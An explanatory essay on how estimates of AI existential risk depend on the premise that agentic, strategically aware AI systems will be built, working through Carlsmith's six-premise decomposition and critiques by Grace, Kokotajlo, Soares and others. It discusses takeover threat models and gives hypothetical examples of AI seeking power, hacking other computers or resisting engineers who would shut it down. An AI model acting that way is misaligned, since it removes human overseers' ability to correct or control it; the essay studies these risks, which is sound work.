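# How estimates of AI catastrophe depend on the premise that agentic systems will be built

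## What the agency premise says and how a risk estimate is built from premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently damage humanity's prospects. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have given very different estimates of its probability, partly because they disagree about how hard advanced AI will be to control, and partly because they are not all estimating the same thing.

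Many of the arguments behind estimates of AI catastrophe rely on the agency premise, which is that people will build and deploy AI systems that plan toward objectives and understand how power would help them. The premise concerns what kind of system people will build, not how capable it will be. Someone could expect AI to outperform every human chemist and still doubt the premise, because that AI may work more like a translation program than like a person pursuing goals.

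*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a study written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, splits the agency premise into two properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Later authors have often borrowed the terms it defines.

### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and bases those plans on a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion. A machine can use any algorithm, as long as it comes close enough to this that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, as we do with each other.

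MuZero meets the condition because it learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to choose its moves. So do the Go program AlphaGo and, as Carlsmith understands them, various self-driving cars. A thermostat does not meet it, because it does nothing close to using a model of the world to reach an outcome. Forest fires and balls rolling downhill fail for the same reason, however reliably they end up in one place. Carlsmith was undecided about AlphaStar, which executes flexible strategies over long games of StarCraft, because he could not tell whether anything in it represents the long-term consequences of its moves.

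A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify for that reason alone, since generating a plan is different from choosing outputs to promote an objective. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith made the same point about newer models and distinguished more sharply between the ability to plan and behaviour that planning drives. A model could have the ability while its text came from some other process, just as people who can plan still pull a hand off a hot stove without planning to. He also judged that the AI agents of early 2025 already planned and acted on their plans, at least in weak forms.

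The condition is weaker than the word "agent" may suggest. Carlsmith does not require the system to have an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) or to be helpfully described as "maximising expected utility". Its objectives may be short-term and may change with circumstances. It may plan only some of the time, or start only when someone gives it a task and stop when the task is done. A system that can only answer questions can still count.

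Not every part of an agentic system has to plan. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with several programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system tries to raise the company's earnings within the law, although no single program does. So the agency premise could still be true in an economy of specialised tools, if people connect the tools in this way.

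### Strategic awareness and APS systems

An agentic planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system can work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that understanding when it plans, so knowledge of politics picked up from a large body of text does not count on its own.

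AlphaGo fails here because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail as well, though he says he had not investigated them. He does not mention MuZero at this point, but a model of chess or an Atari game seems to fall short for the same reason.

Strategic awareness is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which is a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or deployment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the two in a table of Carlsmith's premises, but warns that the two sets of claims in the table are related, not identical. A program might know that it is a deployed chatbot without knowing what control of a data centre would let it do. Evidence for situational awareness is therefore only partial evidence for this half of the agency premise.

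Carlsmith calls a system with both properties and advanced capability an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. He deliberately set this bar low, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. A weakly agentic system lacks planning, strategic awareness or both, whatever else it can do. AlphaGo, for example, is weakly agentic because it plans but lacks strategic awareness.

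### Why the argument needs planners

Power helps with almost any objective, so a system pursuing an objective we did not want has a reason to acquire power if it understands how power would help. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence and treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false for many systems. Planning and strategic awareness enable a system to recognize this reason and act on it.

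Carlsmith worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which a system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price does not count, since the fault lies in its competence rather than its objectives. Carlsmith also describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town when it should supply two. Its objectives are at fault and the harm may be serious, but it is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it. Carlsmith thinks harm from systems that never do such things is much easier to contain, because the power they already hold limits the damage and they do not fight back.

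That is a reason to expect most of the danger to come from strategically aware planners, but it doesn't prove that it will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and that institutions could gradually delegate decisions until humans had no realistic way of taking them back. In cases like these, the agency premise may be false, or it may be true but play no part in the catastrophe. The remainder is the total probability of catastrophe by all such routes.

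Someone can accept the premise, and even be sure that strategically aware planners are coming, and still think an AI takeover unlikely. Carlsmith's 2025 essay lists further conditions for the standard kind of takeover. The system must care about outcomes over a long enough period to seize power and then use it, and seizing power must look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

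### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces the potential value of humanity's future. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and acknowledges that its boundaries are unclear. For example, if the term covered any large fall in the *expected* value of the future, discovering that the universe is much smaller than we thought might qualify.

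Extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add two others, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-run course of events and any realistic means of recovering it. Everyone could still be alive and even prosperous, so the number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A plague that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

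One step in Carlsmith's argument also sets a threshold below existential catastrophe, at more than $1 trillion of damage from misaligned power-seeking (in 2021 dollars). He equates that to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. Damage could therefore exceed $1 trillion many times over without an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith treats even disempowerment as a separate step from catastrophe, because a reader might hope that the AI systems in charge would create a good future.

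### Conditional probabilities

Carlsmith splits the outcome into premises and multiplies their conditional probabilities to get a single number. This kind of estimate is called a decomposition. A conditional probability is the probability of a claim, assuming that certain other claims are true.

Take two premises. A is the claim that people will deploy strategically aware planners this century, and B is the claim that such planners will permanently disempower humanity this century. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 50%, and gives B 20% on the assumption that A is true. Then

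P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

Of a hundred equally likely futures, fifty would contain the planners, and in ten of those fifty the planners would disempower humanity.

The rule does not require A and B to be independent, since the second number already accounts for any connection between them. That number is hard to estimate because the forecaster has to imagine that A has come true and revise everything else accordingly, and Carlsmith warns that people may not manage it. Someone who forgot to make the revision would put B at 10%, its probability as seen from today, and multiply by 50% a second time. The result would be 5%, half the correct answer.

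He names two more problems. The first is that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so simply adding premises lowers the product: five premises at 90% each give 59%, and ten give 35%. Shortening the list may not fix this, because a short list can hide how many separate things have to happen. The second is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Suppose three more of the hundred futures contain an existential catastrophe through AI that involves no strategically aware planner. The full risk is then 13%, but the product is still 10%, and the missing three points are the remainder. For this reason, Carlsmith treats his own product as a lower bound, even for catastrophes that do come from AI systems seeking power.

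### Three ways to treat the premise

A risk estimate can include a separate probability for the agency premise. Carlsmith does this in the first two of his six steps, which give the probabilities that APS systems will become feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. A reader who disagrees with either number can replace it and redo the multiplication. In an appendix, however, Carlsmith restates the argument without a separate step for incentives and lowers the probability of the next step to compensate. The total hardly changes, but the reader can no longer see how much of the doubt was about incentives.

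A forecaster can instead write the premise into the definition of the outcome. The probability of "a takeover by misaligned AI agents" already accounts for the chance that nobody builds such agents, and it excludes every catastrophe that happens without them. The word "agent" can introduce the premise without readers noticing. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith uses "AI agents" to mean, by default, systems that already meet his conditions on planning and motivation. A question that begins "if such agents exist" takes the premise as given. In the example above, the answer to that question would be 20%, while the answer to the question about a takeover would be 10%.

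An estimate may also leave the premise unmentioned. This is usual with "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for reaching the figure. People can answer without having a view on planning or strategic awareness, though many probably have one, and it may strongly influence their answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's finding that AI experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low figures, and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones.

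Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore disagree, if one counts only takeovers by strategically aware planners and the other counts every route to catastrophe. Forecasters who say 10% and 20% may also agree completely, if the one who says 20% assumes that such planners will exist.

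## Carlsmith's case that agentic systems will be built

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true. The probability he gives each premise after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability in 2021 | Product so far |
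|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
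| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that power-seeking AI causes in ways the six premises don't cover. He calls the estimate highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the premises.

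### Where the agency premise appears

None of the six premises states that agentic systems will be built. The first two come closest, but they cover only feasibility and incentives. Deployment enters only with premise 4, which is about what deployed APS systems do. The wording of premise 2 also varies. In his introduction, Carlsmith writes of incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but where he gives the premise a probability of 80%, he mentions only building them.

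The first two probabilities multiply to 52%, the chance that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. The chance that people actually build and deploy them could be lower, because societies sometimes hold back from a technology despite the incentives. In a later discussion of how the world might respond to AI accidents, Carlsmith gives the examples of the United States cutting back on nuclear power after accidents at nuclear plants and people avoiding human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. The chance could also be higher, since someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

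Carlsmith doesn't seem to think many APS systems would stay in the laboratory. He has doubts about premise 4 because people may respond well to early warnings, the systems may have limited abilities or short time horizons, and everyone involved will want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he expects that, if the first three premises are true, the less responsible developers will start using APS systems despite the risk, and others will come under pressure to do the same.

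Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is his own forecast of AI progress, and the outside evidence he lists is about capability. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence. AI experts in 2017 gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question's wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. None of these forecasts covered whether the machines would plan or understand power, so nearly all of the explicit doubt about agency has to be included in the probability for premise 2.

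Carlsmith's 80% is the probability he gives premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build systems that combine agentic planning with strategic awareness and with skills that bring real power. It is not the chance that anyone will try to build agentic AI at all, because AlphaGo and MuZero were already agentic planners by his definition when he wrote.

### What counts as an incentive

Carlsmith uses "incentives" more broadly than usual, so that there can be incentives to make something with a property nobody wants. If people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material for making them, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for tables that don't burn.

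Premise 2 can be true even if no customer wants a system that understands power, because the cheapest way to build something customers do want, such as a competent research assistant, may also produce an APS system. Premise 2 is false only if agency is not useful enough to create strong demand and developers have a practical way to get what they want without agency.

This explains why two of Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting APS systems have nothing to do with demand for agency. He puts the most weight on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness. The other two reasons, which he doesn't rank against each other, are that available techniques may favour such systems and that these properties may develop as by-products of making systems more sophisticated.

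### Usefulness

Planning is a general way to achieve a chosen result in a complicated, new environment. It matters most where there is little opportunity for trial and error. A company selling a new product, a government with a military goal and a scientist who can run an experiment only a few times are all in this position. The smaller jobs within these projects often require planning too, because someone has to decide what information to gather, whom to talk to and where to spend the money. Carlsmith thinks an AI that could not choose actions by their expected results would be severely limited in what it could do.

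Carlsmith's case for strategic awareness starts from a more ordinary ability, understanding what is going on. A system that works among people needs to understand what they want, what they can do, and how it could achieve its objective. If the customer is a company competing for a market or an army fighting a war, the objective itself may involve power, and the customer will want a system that can recognise and use it.

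In 2012, Holden Karnofsky discussed the idea of getting the same benefits from "tool AI", a system that only gives advice and leaves people to act on it. Carlsmith replies that giving good advice may itself require planning. A very sophisticated forecasting system, for example, might do better if it planned which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to pursue. He counts this as agentic planning even if the plans concern only the system's own thinking. The example gives less support for strategic awareness, since a system can plan its own reasoning without modelling what would follow from gaining power over people.

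### Techniques and by-products

Even if a task needs neither property, an APS system may be the most efficient way to automate it. Carlsmith suggests that most useful tasks may lack plentiful training data, in which case developers may prefer a system that can learn new tasks from a few examples over a separate program for each. Developers might create such a system by training agents in a simulated environment full of other agents, or by selecting them through a process like evolution, until they have a broad understanding of the world. They could then adapt these agents to particular jobs, and the agents would keep the agency from their early training even if the jobs didn't require it.

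Strategic awareness may be particularly hard to leave out. Developers already train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which describes companies, governments, computers and AI. This training makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation, although the system would still have to use this knowledge in planning to count as strategically aware.

The by-product argument is that these properties could arise without anyone aiming for them. A program trained only to predict text might, if it became good enough, develop internal processes that make and carry out plans, and its designers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts from information its designers thought harmless, or several modules might interact in unanticipated ways and together behave like an agent. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with natural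 selection, which doesn't plan but optimised organisms for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced humans, who do plan.

This argument partly depends on the one from usefulness. Training is likely to produce planning by accident only if planning helps the system do well in training, and Carlsmith says the two are correlated. A reader who doubts that planning is useful should therefore also be less confident that it will arise by accident. Carlsmith writes that he would be substantially comforted to learn that APS systems were not uniquely useful for some of the tasks we want done.

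### The other 20%

The main reason for doubt about premise 2 is that planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful. Translating between languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond do not seem to need either property, at least at the level of performance AI had reached by 2021. Perhaps the same is true of most powerful tasks. Specialisation has advantages in factories and offices, and a very specialised program may gain little from a broad understanding of the world.

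Carlsmith also notes that the AI systems of his time generally lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That may indicate what the economy will want in future, or only what engineers were able to build. Developers could also choose other designs because they fear the risks, or because they are concerned for the systems themselves, if planning and strategic awareness go together with whatever makes a being matter morally. He points out that not every developer will give these concerns much weight.

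Carlsmith is most wary of his own sense that certain tasks obviously require certain abilities. People have often predicted that an AI will need some ability to do a task because humans use it, and his impression is that such predictions have a poor record. It was unclear, for example, whether GPT-3-like systems or AlphaStar planned at all, though writing complex code and playing StarCraft might have seemed to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars had little of the broad understanding of what was going on that driving might have seemed to require. A squirrel burying nuts for the winter also looks like a planner to someone who doesn't know better.

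Some of these examples are stronger than others. For code and StarCraft, Carlsmith says only that nobody knew whether the systems were planning, so either might turn out to support the intuition. Driving is a clearer case, though the self-driving cars of 2021 operated only in limited conditions, and it was still unclear what driving everywhere would require. The examples justify some doubt, but they aren't enough to determine whether it should be 5%, 20% or 50%.

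Premise 2 would still hold if most AI systems were specialised tools. Carlsmith expects such tools to have a large role in any case, and his 20% covers only futures in which they are "basically the only game in town". The tools also affect the later premises. They could help people control APS systems, but a power-seeking system could take over more in an economy that ran on automated factories and vehicles than in an economy that depended on human workers.

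### The automated chief executive

The clearest alternative to building an APS system is to divide its work among simpler programs. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive with four programs, none of which is an APS system. One predicts earnings and may have an excellent model of the company and its rivals, but it doesn't choose a course of action. The others only write plans, predict what human judges would accept, or divide a plan into tasks.

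If the company connects the four components, it has a model of how actions lead to outcomes, a way to choose the actions with the best predicted earnings from those the judges would accept, and a way to carry them out. Together these amount to agentic planning. If the earnings model also covers what would happen if the company controlled its market, or if a regulator tried to switch the system off, the combined system is strategically aware. This would be intentional, because the designers in Carlsmith's example built the system to do strategic planning.

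A modular system can also include people. The company could have a panel of human judges review each plan, which Carlsmith thinks could be a useful check and could reduce the role of fully automated APS systems in the economy. But he adds that a human who doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does might as well be another program. An executive who rejects a third of the plans constrains the system in a way that one who approves every plan within seconds doesn't, even if their companies run identical software. Carlsmith expects competition to favour the company that approves everything as AI gets faster and human reviewers hold it back more.

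A forecaster's probability for premise 2 can depend on whether she counts a collection of tools as an APS system, even if her expectations about what people will build stay the same. Suppose she assumes APS systems are feasible and gives a 60% chance to an economy with strong incentives to build single programs that are APS systems, 20% to one that relies on assemblies like the automated chief executive, and 20% to one whose tools never add up to a planner. Her probability for premise 2 is 80% if she counts the assemblies, as Carlsmith does, and 60% if she counts only single programs.

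She would then have to reconsider the later premises too. Assemblies might be easier to control than single programs, because people can inspect what passes between the parts. In that case, leaving them out would make the remaining APS systems more dangerous on average. Any catastrophe that an assembly caused would also move from the argument to the remainder. If she changed the 80% to 60% and kept the other premises the same, she would lower the total by a quarter just by changing a definition.

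### Drexler and Grace on whether agents are needed

The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single powerful agent. Carlsmith cites it for examples like the automated chief executive, and notes that Drexler disagrees with him about how useful agents are and how strongly efficiency will push people out of automated systems. Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments are about the value of agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. An APS system needs neither feature, so premise 2 could be true even if Drexler is right about such agents.

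In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that economic pressure favours the dangerous kind of goal-directedness. She models this kind as a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. For many possible preferences, such a system has a reason to control anything that could help satisfy them. For example, a person who wants everything to be red and a person who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes, but they may still fight over energy if there isn't enough for both projects.

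No physical system can maximise utility, because the computation is intractable. Grace therefore calls all real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents" and arranges them roughly along a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows is further along, and one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is near the far end. She calls systems that act less like maximisers than humans do "weak pseudo-agents". Her example is a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to get houses tidy.

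Grace's economic argument accepts that goal-directedness is useful, because an owner can give a system an objective and leave it to work out what to do. But if the owner cannot state exactly what she wants, a system that pursues the stated objective more single-mindedly will have worse side effects, so customers should prefer some intermediate degree of goal-directedness. As a small piece of anecdotal evidence, Grace says that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to those who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also accepts that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyer.

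The effect on premise 2 depends on the kind of weak pseudo-agent. The robot that follows rules would not be an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, so an economy full of such robots would count against the 80%. But Grace also imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It makes strategic plans and forecasts business conditions, but it would never manipulate everybody's brains with nanotechnology, because it wasn't built to behave that way. This system is probably an APS system, if it is good enough at business. If the future looks like that, premise 2 is true, and premises 3 to 5, about the danger from such systems, deserve a lower probability.

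Because Carlsmith avoided relying on utility maximisation, premise 2 is easier to accept, but a high probability for it is also weaker evidence of how dangerous the systems will be. His later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* distinguishes the two issues more clearly by listing the ability to plan, the content of a system's goals and the incentives it faces as separate requirements for an attempted takeover.

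Grace also questions whether a weakly goal-directed system would become strongly goal-directed by itself. Some arguments for AI risk assume that a system with inconsistent preferences will notice that they leave it worse off and fix them. She describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She thinks that failed repairs like this are probably rarer than successful ones, but that nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. She can imagine an economy in which most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, and companies that try to build AI without agency can easily do so.

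### Branwen and Kokotajlo on the demand for agents

Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects customers to keep demanding agents because they want results. In a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen writes that people want to be at their destination without driving more than they want good directions from Google Maps. Advice on which share to buy for the next few microseconds is worth much less than a system that makes the trade, since no human could act on the advice in time. Branwen thinks "the pressure will always be there," even if regulation or fear of rare disasters slows or stops the adoption of agents.

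That is almost exactly what premise 2 requires, since the premise concerns incentives and can be true even where a ban keeps agents off the market. But Branwen's examples support the case for planning better than the case for strategic awareness. One of them is a self-driving car, which Carlsmith thinks plans without being strategically aware. Weakly agentic systems could give customers much of what Branwen says they want. Carlsmith's own examples from business, politics and war, and his point about training on internet text, are more relevant to strategic awareness.

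Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought the 20% too high and compared APS systems with self-propelled vehicles. In the early days of steam, no engine moved itself. This was partly because engines were too heavy and weak, but someone could have thought it might also be evidence that self-propelled machines would not matter much economically. One of the arguments behind the 20% uses the same reasoning, which would have been wrong about cars. Kokotajlo thinks agents will be useful for a similar reason to cars. A conveyor belt may beat a truck on any one route, but once there are roads, a factory can make trucks for all of them. Likewise, a developer could train one capable agent and copy it for thousands of jobs, even if a specialised tool would do most of those jobs better.

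Carlsmith also disputed that claims about which abilities a task requires have a poor record. Self-driving cars did need image recognition and route-finding, and companies automated warehouses with mobile robots when they might have used conveyors alone. He argued that a selection effect makes such intuitions look less reliable than they are. He also argued, crediting Branwen, that some jobs require an agent by definition. If the job is to learn how the world works, make a plan for reaching a goal and carry it out, then anything that does the job is an agentic planner.

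A reader objected that the comparison with cars relied on hindsight, because we know that cars succeeded and it is hard to judge what someone without that knowledge should have believed. Someone who gives premise 2 a probability of 80% also already expects the arguments against it to fail four times out of five, so one case where similar arguments failed is no surprise. Kokotajlo replied that he was only defending the possibility of more confidence. He thought people in 1950 could reasonably have been more than 90% sure that computers would be useful to the military, despite similar arguments. He conceded that this part of his case would not persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition. His remaining argument, about jobs that require an agent by definition, is strong but doesn't establish how many such jobs people will hand over entirely to machines.

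### The shorter version

In March 2023, Carlsmith announced an edited version of the report that was less than half as long (*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith, 2023). The shorter version became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection on the moral importance of the long-term future.

In the conclusion, Carlsmith says he thinks it more likely than not that creating and deploying powerful AI agents will become possible and financially feasible within his lifetime. He expects many actors, some much less responsible than others, to have strong incentives to do so. He gives no number for either judgement there. "More likely than not" fits the original 65% but also a much higher figure, and his remark about incentives would fit 80% or 95%.

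The only number Carlsmith gives in the passage is a total of more than 10%, the same as in his 2022 note. This is now the chance that he will live to see AI permanently disempower humanity, whereas the original estimate was for an existential catastrophe by 2070. The change from catastrophe to disempowerment should matter little, since he had put 95% on such a disempowerment being a catastrophe.

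## How much the premise changes Carlsmith's total

Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2, which concerns incentives, has only a small effect on his total. His six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. If the other five stayed the same, raising premise 2 to 100% would bring the total to 6.4%, and lowering it to 50% would bring it to 3.2%. A reader who thinks agents will probably be a sideline, and gives the premise 20%, would get 1.3%.

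A reader who changes the probability of premise 2 can leave the other numbers alone if her reasons for the change don't affect them, because premise 1 comes earlier and the last four probabilities already assume that premise 2 is true. But if she raises the 80% to 100% because she now expects overwhelming incentives, she should probably also expect more developers to deploy systems they don't trust. That would raise the later probabilities and take the total above 6.4%.

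Without some change of that kind, changing premise 2 cannot raise the total above 6.4%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises together and got totals from about 1% to about 40%, so the increase from 6.4% to 40% has to come from the other premises. He also says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Where the 5% comes from

How many percentage points premise 2 removes depends on when we multiply by it. In Carlsmith's order it comes second and lowers the running product from 65% to 52%, a loss of 13 points. If it came last, it would lower the product from 6.4% to 5.1%, a loss of 1.3 points. Logarithms give a measure that doesn't depend on the order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The natural logarithm of the total is about −2.97 and that of 0.8 is about −0.22, so on a log scale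 premise 2 accounts for about 7.5% of the reduction from 100% to 5.1%.

| Premise | Probability | Share of the discount | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 31% | 12.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | 31% | 12.8% |
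| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1.7% | 5.4% |

Premises 3 and 5 together account for more than 60% of the discount. Judging by Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), philosophers who dispute Carlsmith's argument have also mostly targeted premises other than incentives. His list of ways to resist the argument includes doubts about feasibility, disempowerment and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but not doubts about incentives. Thorstad himself objects to premises 3 and 4. He argues that an agent may find power useful but not want it if getting it means disempowering humanity, just as he would find money useful but would not rob a bank. A reader who halved the probability of premise 3 on these grounds would halve the total to 2.6%. To get the same result from premise 2, the reader would have to cut it from 80% to 40%.

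Premise 2 accounts for a small share of the discount because Carlsmith had little doubt about it. His argument still depends on it, since every later premise is about what APS systems are like or what they do. If premise 2 had a probability of zero, the product would be zero as well.

The same doubt also lowers the total by more points when the systems look more dangerous. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's total was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a total of about 69%. If we replace his 100% for incentives with Carlsmith's 80%, his total falls by 14 points, to 55%, whereas the same doubt lowers Carlsmith's total by 1.3 points.

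It would be a mistake to read too much into the 100%, though, because Soares says he is using his own concept of dangerous AI rather than Carlsmith's definition.

He counts much more as planning. He thinks an AI that can design a nanomachine to do a particular job must already be focusing its reasoning on consequences, and he would call that planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith was sympathetic, but replied that the important question is whether this kind of planning would lead a system to seek power. A system might plan so rigidly, or in so narrow a domain, that a chance to gain power would not change its behavior.

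### Futures in which the premise is false

To include the futures that Carlsmith's product leaves out, let C be an existential catastrophe from AI and A the premise that there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and assume for the moment that such systems are feasible. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

Carlsmith's last four probabilities give P(C given A) = 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Multiplying this by 80% for incentives and 65% for feasibility gives Carlsmith's total of 5.1%. Treating 5.1% as the full probability of catastrophe sets the last term of the formula to zero, which means assuming that AI could not cause a catastrophe unless people had strong incentives to build APS systems.

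The effect of that omission depends on how dangerous the omitted futures are. By Carlsmith's numbers, APS systems are feasible but incentives to build them are weak in 13% of all futures (65% × 20%), so each ten percentage points of risk in those futures adds 1.3 points to the total. The table shows the total for several levels of risk in those futures and for different probabilities of premise 2.

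| P(C given not A) | Premise 2 at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 9.9% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 6.4% |

If P(C given not A) is 9.9%, the risk is the same whether or not premise 2 is true, so people who disagree about the premise can still agree on the total. Above 9.9% the effect reverses, and a reader who becomes more confident that people will want agents should lower her estimate. A value above 9.9% would make sense for someone who thinks agents are fairly easy to supervise but expects humans to lose control of an economy of specialised tools.

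Carlsmith does not hold that view. He writes that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. This puts him somewhere in the upper rows of the table, where the omitted term adds less than a percentage point at his 80% probability for the premise.

The table leaves out the 35% of futures in which APS systems are not feasible by 2070. Weakly agentic systems could still be powerful in those futures, and a 2% risk of catastrophe there would add 0.7 points. It also leaves out catastrophes that happen in a world full of agents but don't depend on them. If A now stands for the agency premise itself, that people build and deploy such systems, the whole remainder is

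P(not A) × P(C given not A) + P(A) × P(catastrophe by a route that doesn't depend on agency, given A).

A danger that is equally likely whether or not agentic systems are built raises the total without changing how many percentage points the agency premise adds to it. Suppose this danger adds 2 points, ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes at once. Carlsmith's total would rise to about 7.1%, and the total for the reader who gives premise 2 only 20% would rise to about 3.3%. The gap would still be nearly four points, but the reader's estimate would go from a quarter of Carlsmith's to a little under half.

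### The three-premise version

In his appendix, Carlsmith drops premise 2 and merges the last three premises into one. He assigns probabilities of 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being difficult in the sense of premise 3, and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%.

The difference between the two totals can't be used to measure part of the remainder. The shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, so it should cover everything the longer version covers, plus catastrophes from APS systems that people build without such incentives. But its total is 4.55%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version, so subtracting would give the extra cases an impossible probability of about minus 0.6%.

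The 35% is not the problem. It has to be an average of the probability with strong incentives, which is 40%, and the probability without them:

0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15.

Carlsmith must therefore have put about 15% on alignment being difficult in this sense when incentives are weak. He explains that the probability should be lower than when incentives are strong because premise 3 requires that dangerous systems still look attractive to deploy, and few would if there were little reason to build them.

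The inconsistency comes from the 20%. In the longer version, catastrophe follows in 7.9% of the futures in which APS systems are feasible, counting only those with strong incentives. In the shorter version, the figure is 7.0% (35% × 20%), even though it covers feasible futures with or without strong incentives. For the two versions to be consistent, the shorter version's last probability would have to be at least 22.6%, even if there were no risk without strong incentives.

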